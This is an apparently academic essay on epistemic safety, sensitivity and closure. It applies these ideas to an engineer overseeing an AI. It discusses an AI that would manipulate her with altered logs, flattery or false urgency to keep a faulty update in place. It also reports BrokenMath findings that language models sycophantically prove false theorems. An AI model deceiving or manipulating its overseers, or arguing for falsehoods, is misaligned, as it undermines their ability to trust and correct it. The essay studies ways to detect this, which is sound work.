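A false-acceptance rate depends on which method it measures, and we can describe the engineer's method in more than one way. Philosophers had the same difficulty when they applied Nozick's condition to ordinary cases, and much of the later dispute over sensitivity and safety depends on how we describe the method.

### The grandmother

Nozick's grandmother sees that her grandson is well, but if he were ill, her family would tell her he was well to avoid upsetting her. She surely knows he is well, because she is looking at him. But she would still believe it if he were ill, so her belief isn't sensitive if the condition ignores methods. Her belief may not be safe either. If the boy could easily have caught flu that week, then in some close world he is ill at home and she falsely believes he is well.

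The family's willingness to lie does not affect how well the grandmother can see, so Nozick considers only what she would believe by the method she actually uses, which is looking at the boy. If he were ill and she looked at him, she would notice. Comesaña writes in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases* that Sosa amended the safety condition for similar reasons, so that it concerns only what someone could easily have believed on the same basis.

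An overseer can be in the grandmother's position. Suppose the engineer installs the update on a spare copy of the system and watches payments go through. If the update had been at fault, a colleague anxious to keep it would have cancelled the test and shown her a persuasive AI-written report instead. She would then have wrongly believed that the update was not at fault, but that does not show a defect in the test she actually ran.

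This solution works only if looking at the grandson and listening to his relatives are different methods. They are different if we describe them as sight and testimony. But we could also describe the grandmother's method as "forming a belief about her grandson from whatever evidence she gets". She would then use the same method in both situations, and her belief would again fail the sensitivity condition.

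### How broadly to describe a method

Epistemologists call this the generality problem. It is best known as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief's standing depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a coarse description of a process, such as "vision", with a fine one, such as "vision of large objects at close range in good light". Williamson accepts that safety faces the same problem.

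Describing a method too coarsely can make people seem to lack knowledge they have. Suppose you see a pencil on a desk in front of you and then walk slowly backwards, still looking at it, until it is a blur and you are only guessing what it is. If all of this counts as one method, then even at the start your method could easily have misled you, so you did not know that there was a pencil on the desk. A very fine description can instead make a lucky guess look like knowledge, because any lucky guess can be described as something like "looking from exactly there, on the one occasion when I was right", which is a method that has never failed.

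How narrowly the engineer defines the method changes her estimated false-acceptance rate. Suppose the shop has replayed 100 past outages that updates caused, and in 10 of them the AI persuaded her that the update was harmless. Her false-acceptance rate seems to be 10%. But in 20 of these outages the logs also showed a database short of disk space, and the AI misled her in 8 of those, compared with 2 of the other 80. Tonight's logs show the same shortage, so 40% is a better estimate of her risk. Two of the 20 outages also happened at three in the morning, as tonight's did, and the AI misled her both times, but two cases are too few to conclude that her false-acceptance rate at that hour is 100%.

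A grader can reasonably narrow the description as long as the engineer can recognize the narrower kind of case when she makes her decision and the shop has enough such cases to estimate a rate. These limits are inferences from the grade's purpose. A philosopher who asks whether the engineer *knows* can't adopt them as easily, because the engineer's knowledge shouldn't depend on how many outages the shop has recorded.

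### Differences the believer cannot detect

Suppose two engineers read identical explanations, one written by an AI that reports what it finds and the other by an AI that approves every update. Are the engineers using the same method?

On an internal view of methods, two people use the same method if their brains are in the same state. On an external view, their methods can differ because of facts outside their heads, such as which AI wrote the text. Nozick did not settle every detail, but he required that a difference between methods always be accessible to the believer. This rules out most external differences and many fine-grained ones, because people usually cannot detect them. Williamson and Pritchard reject the requirement.

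Williamson distinguishes methods externally and very finely. He counts seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf as different bases for a belief. If you infer that two people are married from their wedding rings, and only one of them reliably wears the ring when married, you have used two different methods, even if you know nothing about their habits. He also counts drinking pure water as a different basis from drinking water containing an undetectable toxin.

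Williamson argues that Nozick's requirement assumes people can always tell what condition they are in, which he thinks is false of every interesting condition. In the pencil example, your eyesight stops being reliable at some point as you walk backwards, but you do not notice when. Pritchard argues more simply that people are often wrong about how they came to believe something, and that the safety of a belief depends on the method they used, not the one they think they used. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Nozick's requirement seems to start a regress, since you would have to be aware of your method, then of the method by which you became aware of it, and so on. It also notes that these arguments remove one reason for an internal, coarse view without refuting the view.

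Williamson and Pritchard may well be right about knowledge, but an overseer cannot act on a difference she cannot detect. If she can't tell the honest AI's text from the other's, she has to use a rate that covers both, even though one of them gives her a better method. Her grader may know which AI wrote the text, or have transcripts of how it was written, and so can describe her method more finely than she can. Pritchard's point is useful to the grader as well. Suppose the engineer says that she always looks up the log entries an AI cites, but the shop's records show that she opened them in only a fifth of cases. The grader should then measure how often the AI misleads her given how she actually works.

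### Five ways to describe an AI's argument

The options below are inferences from these philosophers' dispute, which was not about AI, and the numbers are invented. The claim *p* is again that the update did not cause the outage. Before hearing from the AI, the engineer thinks *p* is 75% likely, because the shop's updates cause about a quarter of its outages. The table shows her acceptance rates depending on what the grader holds fixed.

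| What the grader holds fixed | Convinced when *p* is true | Convinced when *p* is false | Chance that *p* is true once she is convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact text, read without outside checks | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| The AI, choosing its own answer | 72% | 8% | 96% |
| The AI, told to defend *p* | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| The AI, told to defend *p* and to search for the most convincing case | 95% | 85% | 77% |
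| The same search, with a second AI criticizing the result before she decides | 70% | 35% | 86% |

The second and third rows differ only because the AI in the second row chooses which side to defend. It defends *p* 90% of the time when *p* is true and about 13% of the time when *p* is false.

The grade depends heavily on which row describes the method, even though the engineer may have read the same words on the same night in every case. If Roush's threshold for rejecting false claims is just over one half, the second and fifth descriptions pass. At 90%, only the description in which the AI chooses its own answer passes. At 99%, the threshold the cautious shop owner demanded, none does.

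The first row is useless as a test of the AI. A fixed text has the same words whether or not *p* is true, so if the engineer only reads it, it will convince her equally often either way. Even a flawless explanation gets a likelihood ratio of 1. To learn more, the grader has to let the text vary, as an honest AI's text would, or let the engineer compare it with something that depends on whether *p* is true. If she looks up the log entries, the text can stay fixed, because the entries might be missing or different if the update had been at fault.

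A description can also be too generous. Suppose we say that the engineer's method is "accepting a sound argument". A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, so there is no possible world in which she accepts a sound argument for *p* and *p* is false. Her false-acceptance rate is zero by definition, and every belief she formed this way would meet the safety condition. But she cannot tell by looking whether an argument is sound, and if she could, she would already have her answer. "Relying on the AI when it is right" has the same defect. A description is informative only if it leaves open whether the claim is true.

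Between these extremes, a grader might hold fixed whatever will still be in place the next time the engineer relies on the AI, and let everything that depends on the truth of *p* vary. The critic is then part of the method if the shop will run it after every outage, but not if it ran only during the test. Whether to let the AI choose its own side depends on how it will choose after the test. A grader who does not know this could report both the second and fourth rows, since the gap between 8% and 85% measures how much the engineer depends on the AI's honesty.

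### Knowledge after a narrow escape

Several philosophers have argued that knowledge does not require safety, using cases in which someone only just avoids error. In one case, from Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, you pour yourself a glass of water and correctly judge that it is pure. The person next to you has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have put a tasteless, colourless toxin in your glass, and you would still have judged it pure. Neta and Rohrbaugh think that you know the water is pure, although you could easily have been wrong.

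In Comesaña's case, Andy is giving a Halloween party at a hard-to-find house, and Judy stands at a crossroads directing guests down the left road. Andy does not want Michael to come, so if Judy sees him, she is to give him the usual directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. You seriously consider dressing up as Michael but decide against it. Judy tells you to go left, and you find the party. Comesaña holds that you knew where it was, although you could easily have had the same belief on the same basis and been wrong.

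Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, agrees that safety is unnecessary but rejects both cases. In each, the danger had passed by the time you formed your belief. Bogardus compares this with a person whose house is filling with poisonous gas and who finds a gas mask at the last moment. That person was in mortal danger but can now breathe safely. Once you have decided not to dress as Michael, Judy's directions will take you to the party.

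This reply needs a limit, or it will make beliefs about the past trivially safe, as Hawthorne found with objective chance. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sally walks into a showroom where red shoes stand under red lights. If the owner might easily have put out white shoes, which would look the same, she does not know that the shoes are red. Yet the choice of shoes is as settled when she arrives as your choice of costume. Likewise, whether the update was at fault is settled before the AI writes anything, but that does not make its reassurance safe for the engineer to believe.

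Bogardus offers a case in which the danger is still present. The world's most accurate clock hangs in Smith's office. A radioactive isotope nearby will decay at any moment, and when it does it will freeze the clock at 8:22. Smith arrives between 8:20 and 8:25 every day. Today she arrives at 8:22, before the isotope has decayed, and reads the correct time. Bogardus thinks that she knows the time. But she could easily have arrived a minute later and read the wrong time from the frozen clock, so her belief is not safe.

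It is not obvious that Smith knows the time. The chapter *Safety* defends the safety condition with a variant of the Halloween party in which Judy tosses a coin to decide whether to have the party moved after giving you directions. The coin lands tails and the party stays where it is, but you do not seem to have known where it would be. The chapter concludes that you seem to know in the original case because a decision you made kept the danger away in all close worlds. Only chance has kept Smith's clock running, so anyone who agrees that you do not know in the coin case has some reason to doubt that she knows the time.

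Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Is Safety in Danger?*, accepts that Smith knows and argues that her belief is safe. On this view, the case only confirms that safety has to be relative to a method, and Smith's method is safe on a suitable external account of methods. Broncano-Berrocal argues that critics who think otherwise have confused safety with a stronger condition, super-safety.

Some other defenders of safety also give an external account. They say Smith relies on a *working* clock, so worlds in which the clock has stopped are irrelevant, just as we don't judge a compass by how it behaves next to a magnet. Likewise, the guest at the crossroads relies on an honest informant, so worlds in which Judy misleads him don't count. To avoid making every true belief safe, they say a method may include the conditions around the believer but never the fact she is judging. Henry's method can include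 good light, but not the fact that the building in front of him is a barn.

That restriction may not be enough. If a working clock is one that shows the right time, a working clock that reads 8:22 guarantees that it is 8:22, and the method is as trivial as "accepting a sound argument". If "working" means only that the clock is usually right, the method is informative, but it is less clear why the threat from the isotope should be left out. Either way, the reply doesn't help an overseer. An engineer who relies on an honest AI may have an excellent method, but she still needs to find out whether the AI is honest.

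### Whether the truth explains the belief

Another response is to give up nearby worlds and ask whether the believer's evidence came about because of the fact it supports. Vandenburgh, in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, develops this idea by writing down the causes of the evidence. Suppose you believe that there is a sheep in a field because you can see what looks like one. Let S mean that there is a sheep and A that there appears to be one. Then

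A = (S ∧ ¬U′) ∨ U

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". U′ is anything that would stop a sheep from being visible, such as fog. U is anything else that would produce the appearance of a sheep, such as a white rock. Vandenburgh calls U and U′ error terms.

Your belief is *causally safe* if it is true in every causally relevant situation in which you would have the same evidence. A situation is causally relevant if each error in it is either actually happening or likely, given your evidence. Suppose you mistake a rock for a sheep and conclude that there is a sheep in the field, and a real sheep happens to be standing behind a hedge. Your mistake about the rock is actually happening, so a situation with the rock and no sheep is relevant. Your belief is false in that situation, so it is not causally safe. This is so even if the sheep could not easily have been elsewhere, in which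 case your belief might still meet the ordinary safety condition.

Vandenburgh applies the same test to the cases of narrow escape. Nobody moved the Halloween party, and people rarely move parties after giving out the address, so the guest's belief is causally safe. Smith's clock was running, and clocks rarely stop, so she knows the time.

The formula also applies to the engineer's case, although Vandenburgh does not discuss AI arguments in this paper. Let S mean that the update was harmless and A that the AI argues convincingly that it was. If the AI argues this for every update regardless of the evidence, U is at work each time, and the engineer's belief is not causally safe even when it is true. This includes her belief about the spelling correction on the help page, although that belief met Sosa's condition. Here the causal condition seems to be a better test of the AI than safety is.

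Its weakness is the word "likely". Vandenburgh considers an enemy who sets a clock to 8:22 whenever it is some other time. When it really is 8:22, the enemy gets lazy about once in a hundred times and leaves the clock alone. You read it on one of those occasions. Vandenburgh thinks you know the time, because the relevant probability is how often the clocks around you go wrong, and most of them have no such enemy. But if you learned about the enemy, you would be foolish to keep trusting *this* clock because others are reliable. Reading clocks and reading this clock are methods with different error rates, so we still face the generality problem, now as a question about which clocks to count.

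### An AI that would have manipulated her

Suppose the update was harmless, and the AI gave the engineer a sound argument for this, which she followed and accepted without being manipulated. But the AI aimed to keep the update in place, and it would have manipulated her if it had found no sound argument or if she had doubted the one it gave. Does she know that the update was harmless?

Debates about free will involve a similar structure. Many philosophers once held that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt described cases meant to refute this. In a case of this kind, Abe thinks carefully about whether to raise his arm, and raises it. A neuroscientist with secret access to his brain would have made him decide to raise it if he had shown any sign of not doing so, but she never needed to act. Abe could not have done otherwise,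 yet he seems responsible for raising it. On this view, responsibility depends on what actually led to the action.

Linda Zagzebski constructed a counterpart case about knowledge. Jones is an expert on Bordeaux, and someone has put a device in her head that ensures she will judge the next wine to be a 1994 Château Margaux, whatever it is. She tastes a 1994 Margaux and recognizes it unaided, so the device does nothing. Zagzebski and Comesaña think she knows what she has tasted.

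Comesaña points out that the device could work in two ways. If it takes over Jones's reasoning but leaves her sensations alone, her belief still meets Nozick's condition, because another vintage would have given her different evidence and so she would not have believed this on the same basis. If the device changes the taste itself, she would have held a false belief on the same basis, so her actual belief is insensitive even when we take account of the method. Comesaña adds that in this second version the belief is probably still safe, since Jones is a connoisseur. That seems doubtful, because if the host could easily have poured another vintage, the device would have deceived her however good her palate was.

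An AI could manipulate the engineer by showing her altered logs, or by pressing her with flattery and false urgency until she stopped weighing unaltered ones. If we describe her method as "judging from these log entries", giving in to pressure is a different method and does not count against her belief. A grader should choose a broader description, such as "deciding after a conversation with this AI", because the shop's payments will fail in either case.

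Sosa's own example is closer to the case of the altered logs. You see a red surface in white light, but a joker controls both the surface and the lamp, and could just as easily have shown you a white surface in red light. Sosa holds that you know the surface is red but don't know that you know. By then he had given up the view that knowledge requires safety, and held instead that a belief is knowledge if it is true *because* it comes from the believer's competence, her stable ability to get such things right in normal conditions.

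Comesaña concludes from these cases that knowledge may depend on the actual process that led to the belief, just as responsibility may depend on the actual process that led to the action. He warns against inferring that what would have happened is irrelevant. Whether a belief came from a competence depends partly on how the person would have judged in other normal cases, so an account of the actual process still has to include counterfactuals.

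On this view, the engineer could know that the update was harmless, provided she followed the AI's argument and would have noticed a serious mistake in an ordinary argument. Sosa's reservation applies to her too, because she can't tell that the AI could have manipulated her or that it didn't. The court that saw the authentic videotape was in the same position.

The AI's ability to fall back on manipulation weakens her evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose that when *p* is true, the AI's sound argument convinces her 80% of the time, and manipulation convinces her in half of the remaining cases, so she is convinced 90% of the time. When *p* is false there is no sound argument, so the AI manipulates her from the start, which works half the time. If she cannot tell argument from manipulation, being convinced raises the chance that *p* is true from 75% to about 84%. In a quarter of the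 cases where the AI convinces her, it does so by manipulation.

Suppose a reviewer reads the conversation afterwards, approves every sound argument and catches nine manipulations in ten. Then the chance that *p* is true, given that the AI convinced the overseer and the reviewer approved, is about 98%. The AI's intentions haven't changed, but the overseer's side of the method has improved. It now distinguishes the conversation that took place from the one that would have taken place if the update had been at fault.

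No error occurred in the engineer's case, but the result of Vandenburgh's test also depends on which AIs are counted when estimating the probability of manipulation. That probability may be small for AI systems in general, which would make her belief causally safe, but it is 25% for this AI, which is too high to ignore. She should use this AI's figure if she can get it, because this is the AI she will consult after the next outage.

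The reserve is dangerous because the AI would use it when *p* is false. If the AI manipulated her only into believing true claims, its success would still be good evidence for those claims, even if the manipulation was wrong. The shop's owner therefore has to know what the AI does when the update is at fault. A record of harmless updates will not show this, because when the update is harmless and the engineer is easily convinced, this AI behaves exactly as an honest one would. The owner can tell them apart only by giving them outages in which the honest AI would have to blame the update.

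## Mathematical and other claims that could not have been false

The shop's owner can test an AI on past outages that updates caused, but a true mathematical claim has no cases in which it was false. The product of 12 and 13 is 156 in every possible world, so there is no world, near or far, where it is something else and we could see what the overseer believes. Proofs are also among the arguments that overseers find hardest to check for themselves, so a test of AI arguments needs some way of covering them.

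### Why every theorem passes

Lewis's rule evaluates a counterfactual at the closest worlds where its first part holds. If there are none, the standard theory counts the counterfactual as true by default. Melchior (2020) points out in *Sensitivity, safety, and impossible worlds* that it is then true that if eight were larger than nine, he would be three metres tall. It is also true that if 12 × 13 were not 156, the overseer would not believe that it was, however she came to believe it. Every belief in a necessary truth is therefore sensitive. Every such belief is also safe, because a necessary truth holds in all worlds, including the close ones where she believes it. The difficulty for sensitivity was already well known when Roland and Cogburn pressed the same objection against safety in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*.

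Pritchard illustrates the problem with Mathema, who works out 12 × 13 on a calculator without knowing that it is broken and displays random numbers. It happens to display 156, and he believes it. His belief meets both conditions, but he is right only by luck.

Replacing possible worlds with probabilities does not help by itself. Roush's first condition uses a probability conditional on p being false. If p is a theorem, the probability that p is false is zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability divides by zero.

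Claims about a fixed program text have the same feature. Suppose an AI argues that the code of the shop's update, exactly as written, never divides by zero. The text and the rules of the programming language determine whether it does, so if the claim is true, it could not have been false. A program that did divide by zero would be a different text. The claim that the update did not cause the outage could have been false even if it is true, because it also depends on the servers and on what customers did that night.

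Some ordinary truths, like the claim about the spelling correction, pass the safety condition just as easily. Hirvelä (2019), in *Global Safety*, borrows a case from Greco in which Fred, who is colourblind, believes that a frog he sees is green. Evolution has made all the frogs in the area green, and frogs from elsewhere could not easily have got there, so Fred's belief is safe even though he cannot tell green from red. Pritchard at first limited his theory to claims that could have been false, and Hirvelä uses this case to show that the limit does not solve the problem.

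### Nozick's exemption

Nozick noticed the difficulty and exempted necessary truths from the sensitivity condition, requiring only that the belief be true and meet the adherence condition. This gives the right result for Mathema, because in many close worlds the broken calculator displays some other number, so he does not believe the true answer.

Melchior objects with the case of Damien, who grew up in a satanic cult that taught that any two three-digit numbers add up to 666. Damien is bad at arithmetic and uses this doctrine to find 352 + 314. The answer is 666, and because he is dogmatic, he would believe it in all the close worlds. He meets Nozick's remaining conditions, but he does not know the sum.

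Nozick exempts necessary truths from the sensitivity condition, so beliefs in them need only meet the adherence condition. An overseer who relied on an AI that declares every mathematical statement true would meet that condition perfectly for theorems, because she would accept all of them. She would also accept every false mathematical statement. With the exemption, the test measures only the true-acceptance rate and ignores the false-acceptance rate, which the overseer needs most.

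### Worlds where arithmetic is different

Another response is to allow *impossible worlds*, where impossible things are true. Daniel Nolan uses them to separate sensible counterfactuals about impossibilities from silly ones. For example, Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which is impossible. It seems true that if he had succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America at the time would not have cared, and false that they would have. On Nolan's account, the closest worlds where Hobbes squares the circle are otherwise much like ours, so the children don't care.

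Melchior applies the idea to three pocket calculators, each of which displays 182 when someone enters 13 × 14. One is reliable, one displays random numbers, and one always displays 182. We imagine a world as much like ours as possible, except that 13 × 14 is not 182. The reliable calculator would display something else there, the random one might still display 182, and the third would still display 182. Only the belief based on the reliable calculator is sensitive, which is the right result.

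Safety is harder to repair because it concerns only close worlds, and Nolan suggests that any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. If so, no impossible world is close enough to count, and all three beliefs are still safe. A defender of safety can reject Nolan's suggestion, but then has to say which impossible worlds are close. Melchior concludes that sensitivity is better off than safety here. Williamson rejects the whole approach, partly because he thinks it conflicts with the standard method of proving a theorem by assuming its opposite and deriving a contradiction.

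Whether or not Williamson is right, it is hard to see how a grader could use an impossible world, since nobody can run an AI in one. But a grader can easily expose the stuck calculator in the actual world by entering 13 × 15, because it still displays 182.

### Other claims by the same method

On Pritchard's later version of global safety, a belief is safe only if the person would not easily have formed *any* false belief on the same basis. Mathema could easily have believed that 12 × 13 is 157, so his belief is unsafe. Williamson's version covers only claims close to the one believed.

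Both versions need a rule for which other claims count. As Hirvelä notes, if Henry looks at a rock in the district full of barn facades, he surely knows that it is a rock, although he could easily have formed a false belief about a barn by the same eyesight. In *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*, Ball (2016) therefore proposes that a belief is safe if the person could not easily have believed a false answer to the *same question*. Hirvelä develops a similar condition and adds that the method must be generally reliable, such as using a calculator. Henry's question is what the object in front of him is, so mistakes about barns elsewhere do not count. Mathema could easily have given a wrong answer to his question, so his belief is still unsafe.

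This rule works less well when the question is whether a theorem is true, because the only false answer is that the theorem is false. An overseer who consults an AI that approves every statement will never believe that answer, so her belief appears to be safe. The AI's defect shows up only if she might have asked about a different statement. Neither Ball nor Hirvelä discusses such an AI, so this consequence is an inference, but it shows why a grader has to change the question and not just repeat it.

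Melchior has a counterexample to Pritchard's version as well. René belongs to a cult in 1950 whose members believe everything on a list containing the theorems that Pierre de Fermat proved and also Fermat's last theorem, which nobody proved until the 1990s. The list contains no proofs. Since everything on it is a necessary truth, René could not easily have formed a false belief by consulting it, yet he does not seem to know the last theorem. Whether his belief is safe, however, depends on how the cult made its list. Fermat also believed that 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ, plus 1, is always prime, and Leonhard Euler later found that this fails at n = 5. If the cult could easily have included that claim, René's belief would be unsafe.

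Bernecker (2020) argues in *Against global method safety* that global safety is too strict. Some methods can produce only one belief, so there are no similar beliefs to examine. Other methods are reliable about a coarse claim but unreliable about a finer one. In Bernecker's example, Mia asks a customer in a football bar how a match ended and learns that it was a draw. The customers always know who won but often get the score wrong, and this one could easily have told her a false score. She still seems to know that it was a draw. Similarly, an AI might be reliable about whether an infinite sum has a finite value but unreliable about what the value is. A grader should score the two claims separately.

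Bernecker's remaining objection is that how well people reason depends heavily on the subject. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds, and their success varies widely with what the rule is about. If the same is true of overseers and AIs, a false-acceptance rate measured on geometry problems may not apply to number theory.

### Zhao's dilemma

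Defenders of global safety can often answer such cases by adjusting which claims count as close. Zhao's *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* therefore describes two cases, and no single adjustment seems to handle both.

Roger's friend Novak works for MI6, the British intelligence service, and is a reliable source on every topic except one. He wrongly believes that MI6 keeps living brains and feeds them artificial experiences. To hide this from Roger, he tells him that MI6 keeps no such brains. Roger believes him and is right, but only because Novak is both lying and mistaken.

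Stella is a creationist who teaches biology. She recognizes that the evidence favours evolution, so she prepares her lessons from reliable sources and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils seem to know this, although she does not believe it. Her school requires her to say that she believes what she teaches.

The dilemma is as follows:

1. Roger's belief is true by luck, so global safety should count it as unsafe.
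2. MI6 could not easily have kept such brains, and Novak is reliable about everything else. The false belief that Roger could easily have formed is that Novak believes what he said. To count Roger's belief as unsafe, we have to treat that other belief as relevant.
3. Stella's pupils could just as easily have believed, falsely, that she believes what she said. If this kind of belief is relevant for Roger, it is relevant for them, and their belief about human evolution is unsafe too.
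4. If this kind of belief is irrelevant, the pupils' belief is safe, but so is Roger's.

Zhao concludes that global safety remains unsatisfactory until someone finds a principled way to separate the two cases.

Sensitivity seems to separate the two cases. In at least some of the nearest worlds where MI6 did keep such brains, Novak would still have denied it and Roger would still have believed him. Stella follows the evidence, so if humans had evolved from some other species, her sources would presumably have said so, and she would have taught that. This is also the difference that matters to an overseer, because it may be hard to establish whether an AI believes the claims it argues for, but a grader can find out whether its arguments change when the truth does.

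### Altering the theorem

A grader can base a test on global safety without settling which definition is correct. The grader changes some true statements into similar false ones, keeps the overseer's method the same, and counts how often the overseer accepts each kind. The test doesn't require impossible worlds, because the altered statements are false in the actual world. The overseer should not know which statements the grader has altered.

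The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The claim that the formula gives a prime for every whole number from 0 to 39 is therefore a theorem, but the same claim with 40 in place of 39 is false.

Suppose an AI argues for whichever claim the overseer puts to it. It can say truthfully that Euler studied such formulas and that there is a deep reason why this one gives so many primes. The overseer finds this convincing, tests ten of the numbers at random, and accepts the claim if all ten results are prime. She will always accept the true claim. She will also accept the false one unless she tests 40, so she accepts it 31 times in 41, or about 76% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, so if she started at 50% confidence, accepting the claim should raise her confidence to about 57%.

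If she tests every number instead, she will never accept the false claim. In both cases she believes the same theorem, which could not have been false, and the standard conditions cannot distinguish the two methods.

The choice of false statements affects the result. If the grader had replaced 39 with 1,000, ten random tests would almost certainly have exposed the false claim, and the method would have looked much better. The most useful false statements are mistakes the overseer could really make, such as forgetting a condition. The rate then also has a clear meaning for theorems, even though no theorem could be false, because it describes the mix of true and false statements that someone in her position asks about.

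### Models that prove false theorems

For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) collected more than 600 problems from high-school competitions held in 2025 and had a language model use each solution to write a false but plausible version of the problem. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad improved the wording and discarded versions that were meaningless or too easy to spot as false, leaving 504. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest areas of a hexagon whose corners are six given points. The altered version asks for a proof that the difference is 40, when it is actually 44.

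Petrov and colleagues gave these problems to ten models and had another model classify the answers. Its classifications matched theirs on 95% of the 250 answers that they also labelled by hand. They called an answer *sycophantic* if the tested model missed the error and offered a proof of the false statement.

The table shows four of the ten models. The last column is calculated from their figures, assuming that half the statements an overseer asks about are true and that the model always offers a proof when a statement is true, which is the most favourable assumption for the model.

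| Model | Offered a proof of the false statement | Solved the original problem | Chance that a statement is true if the model offers a proof (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 58.2% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 48.2% | 73% |
| Grok 4 | 43.4% | 46.8% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.2% | 48.4% | 59% |

These rates measure how often a model argues for a false statement that a user presents as true, not how often the argument would convince anyone. An overseer who found the error in half of GPT-5's false proofs would be convinced at only half its measured rate, but Petrov and colleagues stress that finding such errors takes expert mathematicians.

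Models did worse on hard problems. On problems that require a full proof, GPT-5 offered a proof of the false version 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original and 47.7% of the time when it could not. An overseer is more likely to need help with hard problems, so the average rate probably understates how often she would be given a proof of a false claim. The rates also rose, by up to 15.6 percentage points, when Petrov and colleagues edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself.

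Having a model check its own work helped only somewhat. Petrov and colleagues had two models write four answers to each problem and choose the best. This reduced sycophantic answers by 5 to 9 points, but the models often chose a false proof even when another draft had avoided the error. An overseer that is a language model may have the same weakness.

Telling a model to check the statement before proving it worked better, and cut DeepSeek's sycophancy rate by 34 points. But the gains came mainly from answers that proved the correct theorem without pointing out that the original statement was wrong. Petrov and colleagues do not count these answers as sycophantic, since they prove the right theorem, but an overseer who missed the substitution would still believe the false statement.

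All ten models date from 2025. Those that solved more of the original problems tended to produce fewer false proofs (a correlation of −0.62), so newer models may do considerably better. A grader should repeat the test with the model the overseer uses.

### Machine-checked proof

An overseer can avoid judging the proof herself by asking the AI to write it in a formal language such as Lean. A small program, the proof checker, then verifies that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the statement is false, no proof of it will pass unless the checker has a bug or the proof relies on an unsound assumption. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, so the overseer can look for any that should not be there.

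The AI can then search for any length of time, as with a test on the spare copy of the system, because its fluency does not affect the result. If the overseer had asked for a proof of a false formal statement, no proof she received would have passed. Her method therefore does what sensitivity was meant to require, although the condition itself is trivially met.

The checker cannot establish that the formal statement means what the overseer meant. Suppose she asks whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number from 0 to 40, and the AI returns a checked proof that it is prime for every natural number n < 40. The proof is correct because that statement covers only 0 to 39. If she does not notice that the < should have been ≤, she will accept a false claim on the basis of a correct proof. Petrov and colleagues saw the same kind of silent correction, but here it comes with a checked proof.

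Formal languages also have conventions that can surprise a reader. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, and so does dividing a number by zero. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean. A statement can also be true for an uninteresting reason, for example because its conditions contradict each other and it applies to nothing.

A grader can also test this part of the method with altered theorems. The overseer asks for proofs of some false statements, and the grader counts how often she accepts a checked proof of a different statement. She no longer has to follow a long argument, only to compare one formal statement with her question. But she has to be able to read the formal statement, and in advanced mathematics the definitions it depends on may run to many pages.

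For programs, the formal statement is a specification of what the code should do. The engineer might obtain a checked proof that the update's code never charges a customer twice. That would settle a question about the code itself, provided the specification captures what she means by charging twice, but it would not establish whether the update filled the disk at three in the morning.

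## Arguments whose steps pass the test but whose conclusion fails

A proof checker can check a proof one step at a time because its rules never lead from true statements to a false one. An overseer who cannot take in a long argument about an outage might hope to grade it the same way, testing each step and then treating the conclusion as tested too. That is reasonable only if knowing the steps is enough to know what follows from them. This principle is called closure, and Nozick and Dretske denied it.

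### Stating closure

Closure needs careful wording. People do not know everything that follows from what they know, because most of it has never occurred to them. Someone might also notice that a claim follows and still believe it only out of wishful thinking. Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, therefore states the principle in two forms:

- *Single-premise closure*: necessarily, if you know P, and you believe Q because P implies it, then you know Q.
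- *Multi-premise closure*: necessarily, if you know each of P, R, S and so on, and you believe Q because together they imply it, then you know Q.

Alspector-Kelly rejects closure but concedes that it has strong intuitive appeal. If you know P and can see that Q must be true if P is, it is hard to understand how you could fail to know Q. Those who reject closure agree that deduction usually extends knowledge and claim only that there are exceptions.

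### Hands and vats

Let H be the claim that you have hands. Let BIV be the claim that you are a handless brain in a vat, and that scientists are giving you exactly the experiences you have now. Sensitivity then breaks closure as follows:

1. If you had no hands, you would probably have lost them in an accident and would know it. You would not believe H, so your belief in H is sensitive.
2. H implies that BIV is false, because a handless brain has no hands. You see this and infer that BIV is false.
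3. Your belief that BIV is false is not sensitive, because in the vat you would still believe H and draw the same inference.
4. If knowledge requires sensitivity, you can know H without knowing that BIV is false, although you correctly deduced it from H.

The problem arises because the sensitivity test checks the two beliefs in different worlds. You have no hands in any world where you are a handless brain in a vat, but the nearest world where you have no hands is one where you lost them in a car accident. The vat world is much further away. You would notice losing your hands in the accident, but you would not notice that you were a brain in a vat. Williamson, in *Modal Epistemology and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, shows that this follows from Lewis's rule, under which "if A were true, C would be true" can hold while the same conditional with a more specific A fails.

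### Red barns and conjunctions

Nozick accepted that closure fails for brains in vats, but Saul Kripke devised a case in which the failure is harder to accept. Suppose Henry's district contains both real barns and barn facades, and none of the facades is red. Henry, unaware of this, sees a red barn. If it had not been a red barn, it would not have looked like one, so his belief that it is a red barn is sensitive. But if it had not been a barn, it might have been a green facade, and he would still have believed it was a barn. On the simple sensitivity condition, Henry can therefore know that he is looking at a red barn without knowing that he is looking at a barn.

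Adams, Barker and Figurelli answer that Henry infers "it is a barn" from "it is a red barn". If he saw a green facade, he would have to infer "it is a barn" from something else, which is a different method, so both of his beliefs are sensitive. Alspector-Kelly replies that this preserves closure by granting Henry knowledge of both claims, when he seems to know neither. Henry has no idea that the colour matters, just as in Goldman's original district he doesn't know that he is looking at a barn.

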